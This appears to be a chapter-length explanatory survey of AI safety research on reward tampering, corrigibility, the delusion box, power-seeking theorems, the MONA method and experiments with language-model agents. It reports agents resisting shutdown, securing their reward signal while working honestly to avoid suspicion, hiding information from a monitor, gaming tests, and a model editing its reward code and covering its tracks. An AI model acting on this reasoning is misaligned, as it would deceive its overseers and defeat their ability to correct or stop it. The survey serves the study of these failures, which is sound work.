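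Q-learning would make the same calculation if damage to the steering, rather than a supervisor, stopped the rover half the time. Langlois and Everitt note that agents of this kind do not learn to avoid damaging themselves. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning agents may also ignore changes to their reward function, while agents using some versions of Sarsa, another algorithm, may plan for them. A designer therefore has to weigh being able to correct the agent against protecting it from accidents.

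### What these results assume

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that plans for changes has at most one instrumental goal concerning its reward function, which is to preserve it. This requires three assumptions:

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A rover might rewrite its reward function so that a second rover, after inspecting it, agrees to share a charging station.
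- **It carries no news about how the world works.** If it does, the agent may alter it to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful.
- **It scores states of the world, not its own future settings.** A program that gave a point for every later update would give the agent a reason to provoke updates.

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no instrumental goal to influence that function. This result needs only the first and third assumptions. The agent plans as if it would never see its later reward functions, so it cannot plan to learn from them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings will not fully meet the assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

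### Learning which goal is intended

The agent in the last row of the table uses *direct learning*. It treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the world and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Its objective is still fixed in the sense used here, because it always tries to maximize the intended reward and only its beliefs about what earns that reward change.

Visiting the user has a value of information like any other inspection. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds, with +1 for the wanted kind and −1 for the other. Gathering the rocks, the diamond, everything or nothing is then worth 0 on average. If the agent asks first, it can expect

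$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$$

per step, because it will gather two rocks in one case and one diamond in the other. Everitt and colleagues warn of a programming mistake that loses this benefit. If the agent plans with its best guess from the data it has so far, it becomes an agent that ignores later changes. To see why asking is useful, it has to take account of what it would learn along each possible future.

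The user's answers can affect the agent's reward only through what the agent does after hearing them. When this is true of a variable in a causal influence diagram, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues prove that a direct learner has at most this one instrumental goal for the user's data, under three assumptions like the earlier ones. First, the data must not directly affect the world. If the user's answer also steered a second robot, the agent might try to influence the answer to control that robot. Second, the data must be informative only about the intended goal, or the agent may question the user to find out something else, such as where the diamonds are. Third, the reward must not depend on the data themselves, because an agent rewarded for praise would have a reason to extract it.

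Even if all three hold, the agent may use bad means to get good information, because the proof only rules out a reason to distort the user's answer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. In the grid, a truthful answer is worth 1.5 per step, and neither possible goal penalizes frightening the user to get it.

Direct learning also depends heavily on the agent's starting beliefs. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's words relate to that reward. The designers have to specify this relationship, perhaps by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally. That assumption doesn't hold for data the agent has tampered with, so the agent could mistake corrupted data for real evidence.

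*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake in the designers' model can make an agent ignore its user. In one example, an agent can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the user knows. In one system out of ten, a sign error makes the agent count the −50 as +54. A faulty agent takes the risky option whatever the user says, because no answer could make that option seem worse than the safe one. It ignores an order to shut down for the same reason.

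The result is −50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases yield at most 2, so the average is negative. If the designers instead program the agent to obey every shutdown order, the user can get an average of 0.9, but only if the agent can't find a route that avoids the states where the order applies.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. Banking brings much more reward. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

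Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot affect. Some processes are neither. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and before the toss the agent can change its reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead of winning. After the change, it is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

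One way to make any learning process uninfluenceable is to use a *counterfactual* reward function. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If an agent has to maximize the reward function someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If it has to maximize the one that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write that function itself. But if it has to maximize the one someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing its own doesn't help, because that doesn't change what the person would have written.

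The researchers compared a counterfactual agent with an ordinary one in a small grid. Money is worth 10 if banking is the right career, a stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is, and each step subtracts 0.1. The father stands one square from the start and the mother two. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, whose answer the researchers count as correct.

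| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what its mother will say, but its reward function changes only if it hears her. It makes a pointless trip that would lower its reward under either career. In the second case, the agent's predictions are accurate and asking carries no penalty, but it avoids asking because an answer would make medicine its goal. As long as it doesn't ask, it gives banking a weight of one half and expects a reward of 4.9 from taking the money.

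In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the designers could define the counterfactual by a safe policy that walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds, and start gathering them. Under the three assumptions about reward functions, Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one. The agent will still pursue the wrong goal if people would behave differently under the safe policy in ways it hasn't learned.

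The agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose a rover is heading for a fragile instrument and its operators tell it to treat the instrument as valuable. If the rover had followed a safe policy of staying still, nobody would have sent that message, so the rover has no reason to act on it. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns its goal in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. If the process causes trouble, the user can then replace it without the agent resisting.

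A more basic difficulty, according to Armstrong and colleagues, is that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, designers have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### The delusion box

None of these designs by itself prevents an agent from tampering with its inputs. An agent can leave its reward function intact and feed it false observations. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies this with the delusion box mentioned earlier, an imaginary device between the world and the agent's senses. The box at first passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to turn any observation into any other.

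An agent that receives its reward as part of its observations can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists, so let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, since it brings 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most

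$$P\,\bar r + (1-P)$$

even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an honest reward of 0.5, this happens once the agent is 67 percent sure, and with a reward of 0.9, once it is 91 percent sure. These are upper limits, because the calculation makes the most favourable assumption about not using the box.

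Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward signal doesn't help if the goal refers only to observations, because the agent can make the box show that it has reached the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge, however, tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It would stop learning if it used the box all the time, because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a picture it programmed itself.

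Ring and Orseau's argument covers a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows which world it is in, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. But it avoids the box because it has no task other than gaining knowledge on which it could cheat, so a designer who wants it to obtain diamonds would get an agent that studies them instead. Like BayesExp, which explores for information gain, it has no direct reason to avoid damage that doesn't interfere with its learning.

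If the environment can delete or rewrite the agent's program, the delusion box, which lets the agent alter its own observations, no longer guarantees endless reward. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent would then behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state and use the box there.

Everitt and colleagues add a simple delusion box to the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees four squares at a time, and the reward program counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a particular tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. If the agent needs the same camera to navigate, it has some reason not to cover it. If the reward program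 uses a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still navigate.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If a fixed sequence of steps reliably completes the task, and the reward function gives points only for that sequence, the agent gains nothing by tampering. In the grid, the sequence is one step up, one step right, and stop. But designers who know the right steps could simply program the agent to take them. A useful reward function would have to recognize success however the agent achieved it, and such a function is much harder to write.

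Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward be based on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it currently sees. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond over its lens still remembers doing so. If its beliefs are accurate, it knows that the goal area is empty, so its reward is low. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because they foresee that it would make them stop caring about their health and family.

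The reward program then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and their format may change as the agent learns. For example, the agent might first record 90 percent confidence that the goal area contains a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward program would then reward the opposite belief. An agent that takes such changes into account when planning may try to stop its model of the world from changing, just as the rock-gathering agent protected its reward function. An agent that ignores later changes has no reason to do this, provided that its reward function stays fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions. But it could still gain reward by reaching a belief state that the program misinterprets.

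The agent's beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. If no observation ever shows whether the task is complete, the agent has no evidence to judge by. Hibbard concedes that the agent needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This argument is less reassuring for an agent whose model is mostly accurate but wrong about one thing, such as whether a diamond is real.

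Accurate beliefs do not fix a bad reward rule, even if the program reads them correctly. A rover that is rewarded for turning its wheels, and correctly believes they are turning, will keep spinning them in the sand.

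## From testing what reward depends on to protecting its source

Ring and Orseau worked out what an agent would do with a delusion box once it was fairly sure that the box existed. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run an experiment to find out whether controlling the signal brings reward, and that the result would give it a reason to protect the signal from anyone who might interfere.

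In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Nobody could build such a box, but the example includes it to rule out the possibility that the problem comes from designers measuring the wrong thing. Cohen sets out the argument as six assumptions in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

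### Two explanations of the same rewards

The agent isn't given a model of the world, so it has to form hypotheses about what its reward depends on. The first assumption is that an advanced agent does this at least as well as a person. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do very well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game working out what earns points.

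A person can easily think of two hypotheses about the reward in the box example. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, the two numbers have always matched. Even after a million readings, both models have predicted every reward correctly, so the agent's relative confidence in them has not changed.

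The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the agent does not initially consider the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a program that has only ever played chess, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. The assumption is more likely to hold for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, because the proximal model then adds little to what the agent must already represent.

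Designers might try to rule out the proximal model during training by holding a false number in front of the camera and pressing a button that tells the agent to ignore the reward. But a slightly amended proximal model would still fit the evidence if it said that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Each such exception makes the model a little more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough exceptions could lead an agent to dismiss it.

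The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper reads 0.9, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent's program treats whatever the camera passes on as reward, so the agent receives 0.9. Every test in which the box and the signal differ will favor the proximal model, because the agent learns about its reward only through the signal. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the conclusion that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers.

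### When the test is worthwhile

The agent will run the test if it plans rationally under uncertainty and the test is cheap, which are two more of the assumptions. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the signal would earn 1, and the test takes one step in which the agent earns nothing. If the agent has $N$ steps left and gives the proximal model a probability of $q$, testing is better than never testing when

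$$0.4\,q\,(N-1) > 0.6$$

With five steps left, the test is worthwhile only if $q$ is above 37.5 percent. With 1,000 steps left, 0.15 percent is enough, so a far-sighted agent will test a hypothesis that it considers very unlikely. If $q$ were one in a billion, the agent would need about 1.5 billion steps left to justify the test.

This calculation assumes that the agent can keep control of the signal once it has it. Cohen points out that an agent that merely covered its camera would be a poor maximizer of long-term reward, because people would notice and switch it off. Let $h$ be the chance at each step that someone interrupts the agent, after which it receives nothing. An agent that gets a reward of 1 until then has an expected return of

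$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, honest work at 0.6 per step is worth 60 if nobody interrupts it, and the signal is worth:

| Chance of interruption per step | Return from controlling the signal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8 |
| 1% | 50.3 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 |
| 0 | 100 |

Tampering beats honest work only if the chance of interruption is below about 0.67 percent per step. An agent that can't reduce the chance that far should carry on with its task. If it can, it has a reason to remove the threat of interruption before it tampers, and to work honestly until then to avoid suspicion.

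The test itself may get the agent shut down. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 10 percent and expects it could raise its return to 99, it should refuse any test with more than about a 6 percent chance of getting it switched off. Cohen expects a very intelligent agent to find a test that sacrifices little expected reward in most settings. This is plausible for an agent with many possible actions, but it is an unproven assumption.

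### From inspecting to securing

Holding up the paper is a form of inspection. Once the agent has seen the 0.9, more tests of the same kind have no value, and the main remaining threat to its reward is that someone will take the paper away. It now gains more by securing its position, which lowers $h$. It also acts on its conclusion by showing itself a 1 at every step. The agent may still gather information, for example about who could switch it off, but only to secure the signal.

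In the table, most of the benefit comes from the first precautions. Reducing the risk from 5 percent to 0.1 percent adds 74 to the return, while going from 0.01 percent to zero adds only 1. Cohen argues that the agent would still not stop, because it has no other use for its resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and then builds an ever more secure fortress around its sensors. It would use energy to guard even against a comet, and people would have none left for growing food.

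This conclusion depends on extra protection never putting the reward at risk. Cohen accepts that an agent already almost certain of its reward might leave its own computer alone, since opening it up could go wrong. For the same reason, the agent might eventually stop adding defences, but people might already have lost control of it by then.

The last two assumptions are that an agent with a rich enough set of actions probably has some way to take control, and that an advanced agent will usually beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. Cohen doubts that other AI systems would be reliable guards. If they are also reward maximizers, the agent can offer to secure their rewards too. Rewarding one system for thwarting another would be unstable, because a single slip could give either a lasting advantage. These assumptions are harder to assess than the earlier ones. The box example shows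 why an agent might try to control its reward signal, but it provides no evidence about whether the agent could succeed.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

Avoiding shutdown would help an agent with many other goals as well. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea in theorems about optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes.

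Suppose an agent can go left, where it will be switched off permanently, or right into a hall with two rooms, either of which it can stay in forever. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three final states, and being off gets the highest reward in two of them. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward should therefore go right in the other four.

Turner and colleagues count goals in the same way. They take any reward function, list every version produced by swapping rewards between states, and compare how many versions make each action optimal. Their claim that "most" reward functions favour an action refers to this count. The count gives every version equal weight, although designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling rewards.

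The theorems also require a symmetry, in which the futures available on the right contain a copy of those on the left with only the states renamed. If this holds, along with a technical condition on how the agent can reach the states on each side, going right is optimal for at least as many versions as going left, at any discount rate. Exact copies are uncommon, so Turner and colleagues prove another result for agents that maximize average reward. For these agents, only the patterns of states in which they can end up need to match. In Pac-Man, a move that leads straight to death ends in one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the usual score.

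The discount rate matters because options are useful only later. Let the hall have $n$ rooms, and draw the reward of the hall, each room and the off state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ such rewards averages $n/(n+1)$, so the probability that going right is optimal is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0, the probability is 50 percent for any number of rooms. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it is 65 percent for two rooms and 94 percent for 99 rooms.

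Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. In the two-room example, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 2/3.

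This differs from quasi-option value, which comes from what an agent may learn while it waits. Turner and colleagues' agent already knows its reward function and environment, and only an observer is uncertain about which reward function it has. The results also do not imply that keeping options open is always harmful. For example, a robot crossing a room tends to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

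Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents are rarely optimal and that most real tasks involve partial observation, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, so a count over arbitrary reward functions doesn't directly give the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

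Two philosophers have examined the broader claim. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) finds that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to favour leaving less to chance, preserving their desires and having more choices later, but concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the prediction that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe. Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim but doubts how much it can predict, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a workshop gives more power to an agent that wants to build things, while a library gives more to one that wants to answer questions.

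Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the situation Cohen's last two assumptions describe. But Cohen starts with one goal, a high signal, and works out what would serve it, so the argument doesn't depend on counting goals.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

An agent may not have that goal. Alex Turner, the first author of the power theorems, argues in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that wants reward. The interviewer on Hear This Idea compares this to dog breeding. In each generation, a breeder picks the dog that does a trick best and breeds from it. The descendants may become very good at the trick without knowing that someone was selecting for it. Similarly, a training algorithm uses reward to adjust a program, but the resulting program may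 care about winning at chess and have no concept of reward.

A related objection is that the simplest forms of training strengthen whatever the agent did before a reward arrived, so they can't strengthen an action the agent never took. If an agent has a one in 10 million chance of covering its camera in any episode, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't do so even once in a million episodes. Meanwhile, every reward for ordinary work makes ordinary behaviour more likely.

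Cohen treats the disagreement over the chess case as partly verbal, because a program that aims only to win will behave the same as one that is certain reward comes only from winning. The remaining dispute is whether training produces that certainty when an agent has to learn what counts as success as it goes. For example, an assistant might treat hearing "perfect, that's great" as evidence that it has done what the user wanted. It could then gain from tampering with its microphone's input even if it had no concept of reward.

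A planning agent can predict the results of actions it has never tried. Cohen contrasts this with evolution, which could test a behaviour only when real animals or people carried it out. Sperm banks are too recent for natural selection to have adapted people to them, but an algorithm with a model of the world could anticipate them and adjust its policy in advance. Likewise, an agent that understands cameras can predict the effect of holding a sheet of paper in front of one without having tried it.

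However, an agent that scores imagined futures by its current goal, as in current-reward-function optimization, can predict the effect of the paper perfectly and still have no reason to use it for tampering. Cohen's reply therefore answers the objection about exploration but not the one that a trained agent may value something else.

Cohen also expects agents to value reward because it would be surprising if an agent far surpassed people at earning reward in many kinds of settings without trying to. Evolution looks like a counterexample, since it selected people for leaving descendants and few people aim at that. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and inefficient, and that better training algorithms will discard less rewarding policies much faster. The argument is strongest for agents that still observe their reward while they work. An agent that no longer receives reward after training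 can't run the paper test, though Cohen expects such agents to be less useful for some tasks.

### Remedies that break an assumption

With a short horizon, the test is not worth running, as the five-step calculation showed. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for its next hour of reward. But if the agent can break the clock after an hour and a half, so that the signal to stop never arrives, the period in which it collects reward may never end. The designers then have to ask how long it would take to break the clock.

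One of Cohen's designs combines a short horizon with isolation. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent can act only by displaying text. It can learn from earlier episodes, but it maximizes only the reward from the current one, which ends when the operator leaves or earlier if anything threatens the seal. The agent might manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would gain nothing from affecting the outside world after the episode. The drawback is that it can help other people only through what the operator learns and understands.

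An *imitation learner* predicts what a person would do and does the same. Cohen considers this the safest option, because no person has ever taken over the world and an accurate imitator would not predict that one will. Some other AI safety researchers are less confident. An imitation learner is also unlikely to outperform people.

*Quantilization* is a compromise between imitation and optimization. The agent imitates a person but chooses only from the best-scoring fraction $\delta$ of what that person might do. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1 percent, an action with a one in a million chance under pure imitation has at most a one in 10,000 chance.

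Cohen points out that the method can fail if the imitator is unsure what a person would do. It may then give many strange actions a probability of one in a million because it can't rule them out. If $\delta$ is one in a trillion, the agent can choose freely among these actions and is in effect an ordinary optimizer. Cohen has worked on an imitator that leaves such probability unassigned and asks for another demonstration instead.

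By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is risk-averse. It avoids unprecedented actions because some plausible model predicts that they will turn out badly, so it has little reason to hold up the paper even if it suspects what would happen. Cohen thinks a related practical method called RAMBO might plausibly lead to a safe superhuman agent. RAMBO trains one neural network to choose good actions and another to predict bad results that still fit the data. But its developers tested it by having it learn from fixed sets of recorded data, which is far from the setting Cohen has in mind.

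An agent that uses *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a goal from what people do. This replaces the reward signal, but the ambiguity remains. The agent might conclude that people act to bring about good results, or that they act so that records of human behaviour will reach its computer. In the second case, it would have a reason to take over the computer and keep those records coming. Cohen thinks an agent might initially find this second hypothesis somewhat less plausible than the corresponding one about reward.

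### Approval instead of long-term reward

*MONA* tests the design mentioned earlier, a short-horizon agent that also earns an overseer's approval. At each step, the agent maximizes only

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent still takes steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are useful.

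In a test much like the camera example, an agent on a grid should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both for a reward of 2, so tampering increases its total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they still found a horizon at which it did so without tampering.

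The other two tests used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which raised its measured reward while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. Both versions wrote trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

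In the remaining test, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

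These results depend on the overseer judging plans by how good they look beforehand. In another experiment, approval depended on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from the summary. The hidden signals came back, because summaries that conveyed nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to evaluate, which may be hard if one action can start another powerful program. The method also excludes good plans that no overseer would recognize as good, such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to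 need it.

Approval from a learned model may be too weak to guide the agent. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repeated the grid experiment with various learned overseers. In small pilot runs, the best of these agents never tampered with the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for an agent with perfect approval. Heath attributes the gap to the agent not learning the task well enough.

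## What trained agents do in tests

A trained agent may fail a safety test because it exploited its reward, misread the situation or never learned the task. The score alone often doesn't show which of these happened.

### Gridworlds with no stated goal

In 2017, Jan Leike and seven colleagues published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small grid games, each built around one safety problem. In five of them, the observed reward differs from the intended one, which a hidden score measures. In the other four, the two are the same, and the difficulty is earning the reward safely.

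In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and gave them to four language models. The prompt contained the map, the symbol for the agent and the possible moves. It left out the goal, the rewards and the dangers, partly so that the models would not recognize a known test and behave well. Each model played 100 episodes of every game, with at most 50 moves per episode.

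| Game | What the hidden score measures | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Reaching the goal without crossing a forbidden square | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | Tomatoes that really have water | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | Progress around the track | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Progress around the track | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
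| Off-switch | Reaching the goal without evading a shutdown | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square. The agent sees a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always subtracts the penalty. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence. A model doing that would have avoided the square when watched, and its observed reward would have been close to the maximum of about 40. GPT-5-mini lost observed reward as well, so it had probably not worked out what the square did.

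Tomato Watering is a small delusion box in which the agent can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. Some of GPT-5-mini's reward evidently came from tomatoes that were still dry. But a model that relied on the bucket throughout could have earned about 55, so GPT-5-mini seems more likely to have used it occasionally than to have had a settled plan to tamper.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking got its high hidden score in the off-switch game because of a misunderstanding. One square, marked "I", may shut the agent down. The model misread the letter as an item to collect and walked straight into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it had picked up the item. The score measures whether an agent resists interruption, and the model did not, but it might have behaved differently if the square had a different label.

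A model may not be cheating at a game if nobody has told it the goal, so Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the goal in Boat Race, where the agent earns reward for passing arrows on a circular track. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow, even after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 without instructions and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The Thinking version reached 48.42 without being told. The missing goal therefore explains a good part of the failure, but not all of it.

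Island Navigation, the game about safe exploration, was meant to test whether an agent can learn to reach a goal without stepping into water while it learns. All four models had almost no trouble with it, scoring between 43.70 and 45.98 against an estimated maximum of about 45. They did not have to learn the danger by trial, presumably because they could read the map. This supports the earlier point that prior knowledge can replace dangerous experiments, but it is little evidence of how the same models would explore a place whose dangers they could not recognize.

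The models did much worse in a game that moves the lava between episodes. GPT-5-mini scored −34.12, Qwen3-235B-Instruct −54.67 and the Thinking version −6.54, against a maximum of about 40. In one episode, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava but moved up into it because it wrongly reasoned that it was already level with the gap.

### Why further training reinforced early habits

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximize the observed reward in four of the games. Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts, here four, from the same starting point. It then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices from attempts that scored above the group's average.

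This method can only strengthen behaviour that appears in at least one attempt. If a model takes an alternative route once in 1,000 attempts, only about one group in 250 will contain it. An untrained agent that moves at random finds many routes, but a language model can already read the map and goes to the nearest reward. Its attempts are therefore similar, and training makes them more so.

In Island Navigation, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. They apparently failed to distinguish it from the goal, since reaching either ends the episode. Every step subtracts a point, so an agent that drowned quickly could score better than one that wandered until time ran out. A rover would similarly learn to get stuck if that lowered its score less than a long, fruitless drive. Only one training run, with the largest model, produced an agent that reached the goal reliably.

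Lack of exploration, which Çağatan and Zhao blame for the failures in general, seems to explain them only in part. In their Boat Race results, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over one arrow for an observed reward of about 22, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned 24 by completing laps. A model that discovered laps would have gained little by switching to them, so the main fault lies in the reward.

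The same is true of Absent Supervisor. After training, two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model, which Çağatan and Zhao lacked the resources to train to the end, reached an observed reward of about 40, the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. One would expect the maximum observed reward if the larger model had learned to avoid the square when watched and cross it when not. If so, training turned a mistake into the exploit that the game was designed to detect, and more exploration would not have prevented it, because the agent does earn more reward by crossing when unwatched.

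None of the remedies tested worked. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, and neither did showing the model ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged the model to question the obvious move only delayed the habit. A small bonus for varied output had no effect in the games where the models were failing, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. Training did help in the lava game, where the observed reward was the right one and models of every size learned to do well.

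Developers can also train a model to explore selectively during training, so when a model doesn't try something, that isn't always evidence that it can't do it.

### Editing the reward function

A language model that can run code may be able to edit the program that scores it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was the first demonstration that a model trained on milder forms of cheating could go on to do this. Researchers led by Carson Denison trained a model on a series of tasks that each rewarded some kind of cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished.

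The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward, a situation it had never been trained in. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and covered its tracks in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have edited its reward about 137 times.

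Standard harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model to stop flattering people lowered the rate a good deal, but not to zero. The set-up favoured tampering, because the model was told that it was in training and that its scratchpad was private, and its earlier tasks had rewarded dishonesty. The experiment showed that a model can tamper without being directly trained to, but not how often an ordinary model would do so, and Anthropic made no claim about this.

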